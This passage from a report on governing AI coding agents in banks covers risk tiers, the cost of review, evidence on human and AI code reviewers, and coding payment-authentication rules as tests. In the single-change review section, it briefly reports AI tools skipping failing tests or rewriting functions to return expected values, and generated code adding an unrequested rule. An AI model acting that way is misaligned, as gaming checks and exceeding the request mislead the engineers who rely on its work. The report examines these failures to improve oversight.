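The payment retry could be misclassified in the same way, even with perfect records. If the bank lists sanctions screening as strategic but forgets to list the payments service, the retry is one step from a strategic function and should go to Tier 1. But because it also affects customers directly, the algorithm puts it in Tier 2 without checking the dependency map.

Kang's proof assumes that the rules run from the strictest tier to the most lenient, but the printed list isn't in that order. Moving the low-confidence check and the one-step dependency check to directly after the rule on strategic functions fixes this, because the algorithm then applies every Tier 1 rule before any Tier 2 rule. With confidence and dependencies held equal, a rise in any of the four risks can no longer move a code change to a more lenient tier.

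| Change | Printed order | Repaired order |
|---|---|---|
| Currency routine, staff report only, low confidence | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Same routine in the customers' app, low confidence | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Payment retry, one step from sanctions screening | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Internal log that records customers' account numbers | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

Reordering the rules still leaves a gap. Kang's sample task adds a harmless field to an internal log. Under the printed rules, personal data matters only when a change affects customers indirectly. If the new field held account numbers, the change would therefore stay in Tier 3, where no person sees it, even if it also permanently deleted the old log. Kang describes Tier 3 elsewhere as work where every dimension indicates low impact, so the gap is probably an oversight. One more rule would close it by sending any change that involves personal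 data or that the bank can't reverse to at least Tier 2.

A bank should also be careful about treating the delivery pipeline as internal tooling, as Kang does. The two sample tasks in Tier 3 that involve the pipeline are harmless, but an edit to the files that configure its security scans could also be placed in Tier 3 unless the bank lists those files as a strategic function.

### Moving work between tiers

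Kang lets a bank relax oversight of a type of task after at least 20 clean deployments in a row with no anomalies and a rejection rate below 5%, provided second-line compliance staff approve. Oversight tightens immediately after an anomaly, a security incident, a change in regulation, a wider scope or a new link to a strategic function.

Tightening immediately makes sense, but 20 clean deployments are weak evidence of a low failure rate. At ING, about 2.4% of changes caused a high-priority incident. A type of task with that failure rate would get through 20 deployments without an incident about 62% of the time (0.976^20). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3%, a bank needs about 99 clean deployments in a row, and for 1% it needs about 300. An agent that upgrades libraries might reach 300 within weeks. Changes to a lending rule may never reach that number, and can reasonably stay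 at their current level of oversight.

Meta has a similar rule for its coding agents. Each set of standing instructions for an agent must have 60 days without a production incident, few reversals and a minimum number of released changes before its work can skip human review. Meta also limits how many changes each set may release in a day, which reduces the damage a set can do if it starts producing bad changes before somebody notices.

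### What the productivity estimate assumes

Kang estimates that the three tiers preserve 91% of the speed of coding agents with no governance at all. The calculation multiplies each tier's share of the work by the speed it keeps:

0.70 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.911

Kang assumes that 70% of the work is in Tier 3 and keeps 98% of its speed, 20% is in Tier 2 and keeps 85%, and 10% is in Tier 1 and keeps 55%. Kang acknowledges having no data from live use. The published range of 84% to 97% comes from replacing these assumptions with more cautious or more optimistic ones.

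The share of work in each tier affects the result most. A lending team might have half its work in Tier 1, 30% in Tier 2 and 20% in Tier 3, in which case the same formula gives 73%. If correcting the order of the rules moves 5% of all work from Tier 2 to Tier 1, the central estimate falls by 1.5 points to just under 90%.

Averaging the speeds to get 91% also overstates the result. A task done at 55% of full speed takes 1.82 times as long, so if the shares count tasks of equal size, the times have to be added instead: 0.70 ÷ 0.98 + 0.20 ÷ 0.85 + 0.10 ÷ 0.55 = 1.13. The work takes 13% longer, which is 88% of full speed. That is still good, and sorting would probably beat uniform review with any sensible inputs, but a bank shouldn't use the 91% figure in a business case.

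### Whether past incidents can do the sorting

Rules like Kang's depend on someone describing each change correctly. Banks also have records of which past changes caused trouble, and two banks have tested whether they can use those records to identify risky changes.

ING scores each planned change from 0 to 100 by fixed rules, using factors such as the services it affects and the history of incidents. A score of 60 or more counts as high risk. Kapel and colleagues compared the scores with the outcomes of 175,000 changes over a year. In the two months they set aside for testing, 4% of the changes with high scores led to a high-priority incident, not much above the 2.4% for all changes over the year. Given one harmful change and one harmless one, the score ranked the harmful one as riskier about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

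Three machine learning models ranked the pairs correctly in 61% to 71% of cases, but at least 95% of their warnings were still false. The researchers prefer the model with the best "weighted recall", 0.91 against 0.56 for the rules. By their formula, this is the share of all changes the model labels correctly. A model that called every change safe would score about as well, so the ranking figures are the better guide.

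Royal Bank of Canada's model did better. It uses data such as how many other systems depend on the one being changed, and how closely the change request resembles earlier ones that ended in incidents. The bank decided against having a language model assign the risk score because it could score the same request differently an hour later, which an auditor couldn't accept. In a test on 203 changes, the new model flagged 22 of the 35 (63%) that had caused major incidents and wrongly flagged 18 of the other 168.

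Harmful changes are much rarer in practice than in the test. Only about 183 of the bank's changes caused major incidents between January 2021 and June 2026, roughly 33 a year. At the same error rates, the model would raise about 21,400 false alarms to find 21 harmful changes among 200,000 changes a year. The actual number of false alarms may be lower, since the test deliberately included changes that had caused minor incidents. The roughly 11% of changes the model flagged would still include 63% of the harmful ones, a far better result than the questionnaire's.

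The size of a code change is a weak signal of its risk. At Prime Video, the complexity of the code's structure predicted problems much better than the number of lines added and deleted.

Meta has gone furthest in using such scores. Its system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000 by the time Adams and colleagues described it. To qualify, a change must come from an approved source, pass fixed checks, score low enough on a model that predicts incidents, and be approved by an AI reviewer with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify, compared with up to the safest 50% for trusted agents. The system excludes code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on financial reporting, whatever its score.

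Changes that went through the system caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But as the researchers point out, Meta chose the safest changes for the system, and those would have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. The difference therefore doesn't show that automatic review is fifty times better than human review. To measure the effect of automatic review, Meta would have to send a random sample of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the two groups.

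The evidence supports banks using a risk score to add review, but not to reduce it for the most important changes. Royal Bank of Canada's model missed 13 of the 35 harmful changes in its test. If Kang's rules put a change in Tier 1, a low score shouldn't move it out, but a high score on a Tier 3 change is a good reason to have somebody look at it. Scoring models also learn from descriptions that people wrote. Coding agents describe even their mistakes fluently, so a model trained on older records may become less reliable as agents write more of the requests.

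### When a review pays for itself

Sorting needs some idea of how much review is worth buying. Let *p* be the chance that a change contains a serious defect, *c* the share of such defects that a review catches, *L* the cost of the failure if the defect gets through, and *R* the cost of the review. Without a review, the bank expects to lose *p* × *L*. With one, it pays *R* and still expects to lose *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* on the defects the reviewer misses. The review pays when the saving is larger than its cost:

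*p* × *c* × *L* > *R*

Suppose a review costs $150 and a failure costs $5,000. If review catches every defect, it pays for itself when the probability of failure, *p*, is above 150 ÷ 5,000, or 3%. If it catches half, the break-even probability doubles to 6%. Measured catch rates vary widely, so the catch rate, *c*, deserves as much attention as the other terms.

The formula can also help decide how many people should review a change. Suppose each reviewer catches half of the remaining defects. The second reviewer then has half as many to find as the first, and the fourth has an eighth as many, so a fourth review is worthwhile only if the original defect rate is above 48%. The bank would do better to have the fourth person spend longer on a Tier 1 design than approve every routine change.

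Review is easier to justify when failures cost more. Kapel and colleagues cite estimates that infrastructure failures can cost $100,000 an hour and failures of critical applications up to $1 million. If a failure costs $100,000 and review catches half of defects, a $150 review pays for itself once more than 0.3% of changes are defective. By the estimate above, about one in a thousand changes flagged by Royal Bank of Canada's model would be harmful. With the same review cost and catch rate, reviewing them pays for itself if a major incident costs more than $300,000.

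### Rare and very large losses

The calculation works well for failures that happen often enough to count, but badly for the ones banks fear most, because *p* is too small to measure and *L* is enormous.

Suppose a fault in a payments system could cost $500 million, and a review would catch it half the time. If such a fault occurs in one change in 100,000, reviewing each change saves an expected $2,500, far more than the $150 it costs. If it occurs in one change in 10 million, the review saves only $25, less than it costs. A bank can't tell from its records which rate is right. After a million changes without such a loss, which is five years' work at 200,000 a year, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million at 95% confidence, and at that rate each review saves $750. The bank would need about five million changes without such a loss, or 25 years of them, to show that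 reviews cost more than they save, and the software would have changed many times by then.

An average also counts one loss of $500 million the same as 100,000 losses of $5,000. A bank can budget for the small losses, but the large one may threaten its capital. Some of the harm from the large loss falls on customers and other banks, so the bank's own loss calculation leaves it out.

When one coding agent upgrades a library in thirty programs, it may make the same wrong assumption in all thirty, and they may fail at the same time. Thirty separate calculations of *p* × *L* would miss that. The bank should treat the upgrade as a single large change with a large potential loss, and review the first program much more carefully than the other twenty-nine.

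Fixed rules such as Kang's strategic functions and Meta's exclusion of financial-reporting code therefore make sense for the worst cases, whatever the averages are. A bank can reserve the formula for the many changes in between.

The pipeline can also reduce the loss itself by releasing a payments change to 1% of customers first. A fault that would have cost $500 million might then cost $5 million. If one change in a million has such a fault, the expected saving from a review drops from $250 to $2.50. But somebody has to notice the fault while only 1% of customers have the new version. In the case of the retry, the team's dashboard would have shown fewer failed payments, and the bank would have released the change to everyone the next day.

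## Human review before release

When a bank requires a person to check a change, the value of the check depends heavily on how well that person reads the code. Reviewers have more to read when AI writes the code, and often nobody can explain it to them.

### Reviewing one change

A product manager wants the bank to waive its £15 overdraft fee, from 1 March, for personal customers who end the day overdrawn by £10 or less. An engineer passes the request to a coding agent, which submits a pull request that a colleague has to review. It changes 260 lines in seven files and comes with a neat summary and tests that all pass.

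The colleague starts from the request, not the summary, and notes what should happen: who stops paying, from which date and at what balance. The colleague then checks the list of changed files. The fee calculation belongs there, but a rewritten routine for handling dates doesn't, so the colleague asks the engineer to explain it or move it to a separate pull request. Some additions do harm. In QA Financial's *Deep Dive*, David Colwell of Tricentis, which sells software testing tools, describes generated code that invented a rule for people aged 43, based on a regulation the AI tool had found online. Nobody had asked for the rule, and the tests missed it because nobody had thought to test that age.

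The colleague next reads the code where a mistake would do the most harm, which here is the line that decides whether to charge. The colleague also checks what happens if the nightly job stops halfway and restarts, since it might charge some customers twice. The colleague also has to read files that the agent didn't change. If business accounts use the same fee calculation, they will get the exemption too, and nothing in the 260 lines shows this. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that only 22.8% of the bugs they collected from one large company's private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in open-source projects. A bank's code is probably more like the company's.

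The colleague then reviews the tests. The agent wrote them, so they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Tests that use balances of £9 and £11 overdrawn, for example, leave £10 untested. The colleague works out a few answers by hand, then changes "£10 or less" to "less than £10" in a copy of the code and runs the tests again. If the tests still pass, they don't check the limit. The colleague also looks for deleted or skipped tests, because Colwell warns that an AI tool may skip a failing test or rewrite the function to return the expected value.

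Programmers are worse at judging AI-written checks than they think. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a result. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, about as well as guessing, and were equally confident about both. Plain-language explanations didn't help overall. Participants did worse with poor explanations than with good ones, yet were more confident with poor explanations than with none, which is a good reason to read the agent's summary last. Colwell advises testers to ask an AI assistant to explain a pull request. This may raise useful questions but, on this evidence, is a poor way to answer them. The functions were small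 exercises and the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the percentages may not apply to a bank's software.

Omissions are harder to find because the screen doesn't show them, so the colleague goes back to the notes made at the start. The agent may have ignored the start date, or left the old rule in the text message that warns customers about the fee. The software may not record why a customer wasn't charged, which the complaints team will need to know, and there may be no quick way to switch the exemption off.

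The colleague should approve the change only if they could explain it to the engineer on call at night. They can fairly reject a pull request that is too large or obscure to explain, even if nobody has found a bug in it. The product manager decides whether small firms should get the exemption, and compliance staff decide whether the bank must notify customers, so the colleague refers these questions to them and holds the change until they answer. All this would be hard to do in ten minutes, the average time a review takes at Royal Bank of Canada.

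### Who may approve an agent's change

The engineer who gave the agent the task should read the result first and be ready to answer for it. But that engineer can't also be the independent reviewer, as the EU's Article 17 implies. They worded the request and decided when the result was good enough, so they probably share any misunderstanding in the result.

Open-source projects often have looser review practices. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in public GitHub projects, the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agent-written changes look better reviewed than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and worse reviewed if the developer counts as the author. A bank that reports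 the share of its changes with independent review therefore has to state how it counts such developers.

A second person can also lose their independence during the review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that when people got involved they were often steering the agent rather than evaluating its work. If a colleague comments "cover joint accounts too" and the agent rewrites forty lines in response, the colleague who approves those lines is approving a change they requested. Somebody else should check them, and the first engineer can do it.

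| Who directed the agent | Who approves | Is there an independent check? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | Engineer A | No |
| Engineer A | A second agent, then engineer A | No |
| Engineer A | Engineer B, after reading the code | Yes |
| Engineer A | Engineer B, after reading only an AI reviewer's report | On paper, but B may know too little to refuse |
| Engineer A, then engineer B during the review | Engineer B | Only for the code that B didn't ask for |
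| Nobody on the day, because the agent runs on a schedule | The engineer who wrote its standing instructions | No |

Two engineers who routinely approve each other's changes satisfy a rule requiring a second person's approval, but each may come to expect approval in return. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) treats it as a warning sign when one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A small payments team will often reach that share, so it needs an occasional reviewer from outside the team.

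### AI reviewers

Citi uses coding agents to review code. Nikhil Joshi, chief information officer for the bank's markets technology, said they had carried out more than a million reviews, according to American Banker, or about 25 for each of 40,000 developers. Citi gives the agents its coding and engineering standards, and a human developer oversees the work once they finish. The figure doesn't show how many bugs the agents found or how often developers overruled them. Joshi grouped code review with tasks that are deterministic and easy to test. That is true of checking code against written standards, but not of deciding whether an overdraft rule does what the bank intended.

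The best AI reviewers now find many bugs. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,800 past pull requests, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of the open-source cases. An agent running Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. A review cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where finding more of the bugs required knowledge of the project.

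The same researchers estimate that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. Both figures depend on how they chose the bugs. Half were bugs that human reviewers had commented on, and the rest were bugs that people had missed and repaired later. The agent found 64.2% of the missed bugs, and 50 plus half of 64.2 is 82.1. The 64.2% is the useful result because human reviewers had missed those bugs. However, the benchmark doesn't count false alarms, and the best agent wrote about six comments per review. If a bank ran it on 200,000 changes a year and a person spent two minutes on each comment, checking the comments would take about 42,000 hours.

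AI reviewers do worse on code that already looks right. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 agent-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter tests. The best model accepted 45% of the wrong patches at high effort, and the cheapest accepted 78% at low effort. Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a review tool, so the unflattering result is more credible.

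The three models rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, or 8.6%. Shen and colleagues also calculate that about 16.7% of Django patches that pass the standard tests are wrong, or 167 in every 1,000. A reviewer with the best model's miss rate would block 92 of those 167 and let 75 through. With the average false-alarm rate, it would also reject about 71 of the 833 correct patches. Wrong patches would make up 9% of those it accepts, down from 17% before review. That is a useful reduction, but someone else would still have to find the remaining 75.

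Catch rates vary widely with the test. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest systems they tried detected about a third of the known defects across 584 pull requests, while Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, detected 8.1%. A bank can't assume that a catch rate from someone else's benchmark will apply to its own ledger software.

The mistakes that matter most to banks may be the ones AI reviewers have in common. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent planted one bug in each of five functions and asked AI models to find it. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how specialised the knowledge needed to find the bug was, and a panel of models from three companies showed the same range. One function estimated an interest rate between two quoted rates. In all five runs, the reviewer raised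 a side issue about sorting, missed that the estimation method was wrong and declared the code correct.

An error in how software estimates an interest rate between two known terms is easy to miss. If the two-year rate is 3% and the three-year rate is 4%, a straight line between them gives 3.5% for two and a half years. Another method is to draw the line between the total interest for each term, which is 6% over two years and 12% over three. That gives 9% over two and a half years, or 3.6% a year. Both calculations look sensible, and only the contract or the bank's policy determines which one is right. On a £100 million loan, the difference is £100,000 a year.

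An AI reviewer is therefore a useful additional check, but it doesn't replace the second person. Using a different company's model removes some shared errors, but that model still can't apply a rule that nobody wrote down. The reviewer also follows instructions written by bank staff, and an engineer who can edit them can make the review more lenient. A separate team should control those instructions, as it should control the security scans.

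*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers, 25 of them at a large European bank. Several expected AI to do a first review and leave design and business logic to people. One doubted that AI should both write and review code, arguing that it would not catch its own mistakes.

The order of the human and AI reviews may matter. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The experts found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time, because the AI comments drew their attention elsewhere. A colleague reviewing the overdraft change would do better to read the charging code before opening the AI reviewer's list.

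### What human reviewers do with AI-written code

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, but described much the same checks for both. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, engineers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but reviewed it no more thoroughly. White (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, found that 20 computer science students did not accurately judge how much mental effort they spent reading code with AI help.

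Reviewers may stop being wary of AI-written code where everyone uses AI tools. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's job title and AI use. Disclosing AI use made no detectable difference to the ratings, but engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior engineer's work. Reviewers could therefore rate an agent's change too highly if it is submitted under a principal engineer's login, though job title made no difference to how many comments they left. Some participants left no comments on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

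Habit seems to weaken review over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub by 400 repeat reviewers. The reviewers approved 30.1% in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents may have improved during 2025, which would justify more approvals, and the study had no measure of code quality to rule that out.

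A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the rise in approvals remained after allowing for the date and the size of the change. Contrary to expectation, reviewers' comments did not become lazier before approvals rose, so they would not have given managers an early warning.

The GitHub data that Agarwal and colleagues collected seem to contradict this. Among merged agent-written changes, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. Both trends could be real if more changes get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

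Adding AI reviewers makes decisions faster, but it isn't clear that it makes them better. Zhong and colleagues studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects. In many projects, reviews that AI agents started, or that involved several agents, were faster than human-only review. Most combinations of people and AI scored worse on quality, but the researchers measured quality by warning signs, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a missing explanation, rather than by bugs. Projects also used agents more on large changes, which probably explains part of the poor score.

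In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Human reviewers also exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing human-written code.

### What the vendors report

Companies that sell testing, monitoring and measurement tools publish more alarming figures, which help them sell their products. CloudBees, which sells tools for releasing software, surveyed 200 technology leaders. Bulda and Degtiarenko report that 92% were confident in AI-generated code and 81% had seen more production problems linked to it. The 81% doesn't show that code quality fell, because firms that produce more code would have more problems even if the code were no worse.

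New Relic, which sells monitoring software, found that leaders rated AI-written code above their own staff's, but that it caused almost twice as many critical problems in live use as peer-reviewed human code, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*. Most teams said they often released AI-written code without checking it line by line. The comparison is therefore partly between reviewed and unreviewed code, so it is at least as much evidence for review as it is against AI-written code.

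Faros, whose software measures engineering teams, studied records of their work instead of opinions. According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, its 2025 study covered more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams and compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, developers merged 98% more pull requests, the average pull request was 154% larger, and review time was 91% higher. Such records are better evidence than a survey, but teams change in other ways as they adopt AI, and the method can't separate those changes from the effects of AI.

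Faros' newer study of 22,000 developers, *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), found that bugs per developer rose 54%, compared with 9% in the 2025 study. Developers also finished more tasks, 21% more in the first study and 34% more in the second. Bugs per task therefore fell by roughly 10% in the first study and rose by roughly 15% in the second. The newer study also found that 31% more pull requests were merged without any review.

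### How much more work reviewers have

Some firms are deliberately increasing the number of pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that committed in mid-2025 to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The 2025 Faros figures give some idea of the effect on reviewers. With 1.98 times as many pull requests and 1.91 times as much review time for each, total review time would be 3.8 times as high. Developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues reported a median of three hours of review a week, which would rise to more than eleven.

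That calculation holds only if the review time in the Faros data is time that people spend reading. It probably also includes waiting, such as the two days when a pull request sits untouched over a weekend. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that in the 2026 data the median wait for a first review rose by 156.6% and the median time in review by 441.5%. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers wrote fewer comments.

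If the time is mostly waiting, the figure of 3.8 measures growth in the number of pull requests open at once, whether or not anyone works longer hours. In a steady queue, the average number of items equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. A team that merges 20 pull requests in a five-day week, with each open for one day, has four open at a time. With the Faros increases, it merges about 40 a week, each stays open for 1.9 days, and about 15 are open at a time, or 3.8 times as many.

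The actual review hours depend on how carefully people read. Pull requests also grew by 154%, so there are about five times as many changed lines.

| What reviewers do | Total review hours | Time per changed line |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their total hours the same | Unchanged | 20% of before |
| Spend the same time on each pull request | 2.0 times | 39% of before |
| Spend 91% longer on each pull request | 3.8 times | 75% of before |
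| Read each line as carefully as before | 5.0 times | Unchanged |

These estimates are rough, because multiplying average increases across teams doesn't give the average of the products. Some of the added lines are also tests or repetitive code that people can read quickly. But even if reviewers spent 91% longer on each pull request, they spent less time on each line than before.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

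Keeping changes small is the best-supported practice. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the odds that an AI reviewer caught a bug fell by about 40% with each standard deviation increase in the size of the change, and mixing several kinds of edit in one change lowered them further. They also cite older research on human reviewers, which found that larger changes get a smaller proportion of useful comments. A bank can tell its agents to submit the date routine separately from the overdraft rule. One person should still see the whole series, because several small changes can add up to a design that nobody approved.

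A bank can also limit how many pull requests each engineer may have open. With a limit of three, a team of ten never has more than thirty waiting, and an engineer at the limit has a reason to review a colleague's change instead of generating a fourth of their own. Nobody seems to have tested such a limit on AI-written code. Engineers could get around the limit by making each pull request bigger, so the bank would need to limit their size too.

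Tracking review times and rejection rates takes little extra work, since the code platform already records the data. Approving 400 lines after 90 seconds is an obvious warning sign, but a long review proves little, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, auditing long unbroken runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rates beside the bugs that appeared later. They haven't tested these ideas, and banks would need to set the audit threshold carefully. A reviewer who rightly approves 90% of changes will approve the next 20 in a row about 12% of the time, and the probability falls below 1% only at 44 in a row.

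Approval rates can't show whether a reviewer who rejects less has become careless or is receiving better code. To find out, the bank has to know how many faults there were to find, so it can plant some, as airports do when they show images of fake weapons to staff who watch baggage scanners. Someone adds a known fault to a change, the pipeline prevents that version from being released, and the bank records whether the reviewer noticed. Individual scores would be unreliable, because a reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted faults could have a true detection rate from about 48% to 86%. Planting 200 across a department would give a much better estimate. Reviewers may resent the test, and it takes some of their limited time, but a few planted faults each month are enough.

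Yang and colleagues recommend that organisations build a benchmark from their own past bugs. For a bank, that would mean giving an AI reviewer the pull requests that led to incidents and checking whether it finds the faults. Human reviewers may remember the incidents, so planted faults are a better test for them.

Sign-off by a senior engineer seems sensible for changes to payments or customer access, but there is little direct evidence that it catches more problems. In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, senior reviewers were not significantly less influenced by the author's title than junior ones. Senior engineers' time is also scarce. New Relic reports that site reliability and DevOps engineers, who keep live systems running, lose up to a third of their week to fixing AI-written code. Spending 40 minutes on each of a team's 40 weekly pull requests would take a senior engineer almost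 27 hours, so a bank has to reserve senior sign-off for its riskiest tier of changes.

### The case against relying on the reviewer

In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board wanted firms to make someone responsible for the whole process instead of relying on a person to check each output. Much of the evidence on code review supports them. Programmers did no better than chance at spotting wrong assertions, approvals rose as reviewers gained experience, and review queues grew faster than anyone could read them. All of these problems can occur even when records show that a person approved every change.

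But the executives were talking about generative AI in general, and code differs from most of what it produces. If a chatbot answers a million customers, a person checking every answer must read a million answers. The overdraft rule needs one careful review, and then it runs every night on every account. If the bank has two million personal accounts, forty minutes of review covers two million decisions on the first night. The bank can also hold the rule back until the reviewer has finished, but it can't keep a customer waiting long for a chatbot's reply.

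Making one manager responsible for the whole process can't replace review by a second person. A manager who answers for all payments software won't notice one line that exempts a friend's account, but a colleague who reads the change might, and the engineer who wrote it knows that. People also seem to read code differently when they expect to answer for it. One engineer in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an interview study, described having to check AI output line by line because "I'm accountable for it". The same engineer found the work harder than before, so a bank that relies on this sense of duty also has to limit how much it asks of each person.

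Many of the practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed also argued for review because it is how a team comes to understand its own code. These are opinions from blogs and forums, and nobody has measured the effect in a bank. But if an agent wrote the overdraft rule and an AI reviewer approved it, possibly no person will read the rule until an engineer has to repair it.

The executives' proposal works best alongside the gate, because individual reviewers can't solve some problems. A reviewer with forty pull requests waiting can reject one of them but can't slow the agents down. If reviewers catch only half of the planted faults one month, the person responsible for the whole process can stop the agents from opening new pull requests until the queue is short enough for people to read properly.

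## Building legal rules and records into the delivery pipeline

Reviewers have more time for questions of judgment if the delivery pipeline rejects every change that breaks a written rule before it reaches them. Somebody first has to turn each rule into a test with a definite answer, a practice engineers call *policy as code*. The bank also has to keep evidence that the test ran.

### From a legal exemption to a blocked release

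EU law normally requires *strong customer authentication* for electronic payments. Customers must prove who they are with at least two of three things: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or a physical feature (a fingerprint). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out exemptions. Article 16 lets a bank skip authentication for a remote payment, such as an online purchase, of up to €30. The customer's earlier payments since the last authentication must also total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

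Even a rule this short is easy to get wrong in code. The regulation lists its conditions as (a) and (b) or (c), where (a) is the €30 limit, and most programming languages group that as "(a and b) or c". An agent that copied the wording would let a customer send €5,000 without authentication if they had made no more than five payments since they last authenticated.

Compliance staff and engineers therefore need to agree on what the rule means before anyone writes code. They start with a *control objective*, the result the bank has to achieve. In this case, every remote payment must be authenticated unless an exemption covers it. They then turn the objective into conditions that a program can test, with help from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which answers banks' questions about the regulation.

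EBA's *Contactless payments at point of sale* explains that a bank can choose either the €100 limit or the five-payment limit. A customer can make a hundred payments of €1 under the first, and can spend more than €100 under the second.

The exact limit is less clear. The regulation allows the exemption while the earlier total "does not exceed" €100, so a customer who has spent exactly €100 could make one more payment without authenticating. But EBA's *Application of limits for Strong customer authentication (SCA) exemption* says that banks that check both limits on every payment should authenticate as soon as either is "reached", which would require that customer to authenticate. Under the five-payment limit, the same difference in wording determines whether a customer can make five or six payments of €30 without authenticating. Banks can authenticate in doubtful cases because the exemption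 is optional.

A bank need not include declined payments in the running total, according to EBA's *Unsuccessful authentications and declined transactions effect on the counters of cumulative amount*. It must keep a separate total for each card or other payment instrument, but an account holder doesn't get a second allowance by letting somebody else use the account, according to EBA's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*.

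If a bank chooses the €100 limit and authenticates customers who have reached it exactly, it can write the rule as seven test payments.

| Test | New payment | Paid on the same card since the last authentication | Correct result | Mistake the test catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €30.00 | Nothing | Exempt | Coding the limit as "less than €30" |
| 2 | €30.01 | Nothing | Authenticate | Grouping the conditions wrongly |
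| 3 | €30.00 | €90.00 | Exempt | Counting the new payment towards the €100 |
| 4 | €5.00 | €100.00 | Authenticate | Treating exactly €100 as under the limit |
| 5 | €5.00 | €90.00, and a declined €25.00 | Exempt | Counting declined payments |
| 6 | €20.00 | €40.00, and €80.00 on another card | Exempt | Adding up all the customer's cards |
| 7 | €5.00 | €105.00, all on the previous day | Authenticate | Resetting the total overnight |

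The engineers keep these payments in a file that compliance staff own, and the pipeline runs them against every change to the payments software. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to make the exemption check faster, and the agent moves each customer's running total into fast temporary memory that clears every 24 hours. The agent's own tests finish within seconds, so none covers a second day. Test 7 fails, so the pipeline blocks the release and reports which payment failed. Without that test, the bank would release the change, and a customer could make four payments of €30 every day, or €840 a week, without authenticating.

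The limits also vary by country and over time. Banks outside the euro area convert them at the European Central Bank's reference rate and may round only to a figure unlikely to breach the euro limit, according to the EBA's *Currency conversion of the EUR thresholds contained in the RTS*. The FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021) sets separate UK limits of £25, £85 and five payments. The EU is replacing the payments law behind the exemption. The European Parliament has scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the new provisions will apply from late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Each coded rule therefore needs a country, a start date, a link to its legal source and a named person who updates it.

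### The checks a change passes through

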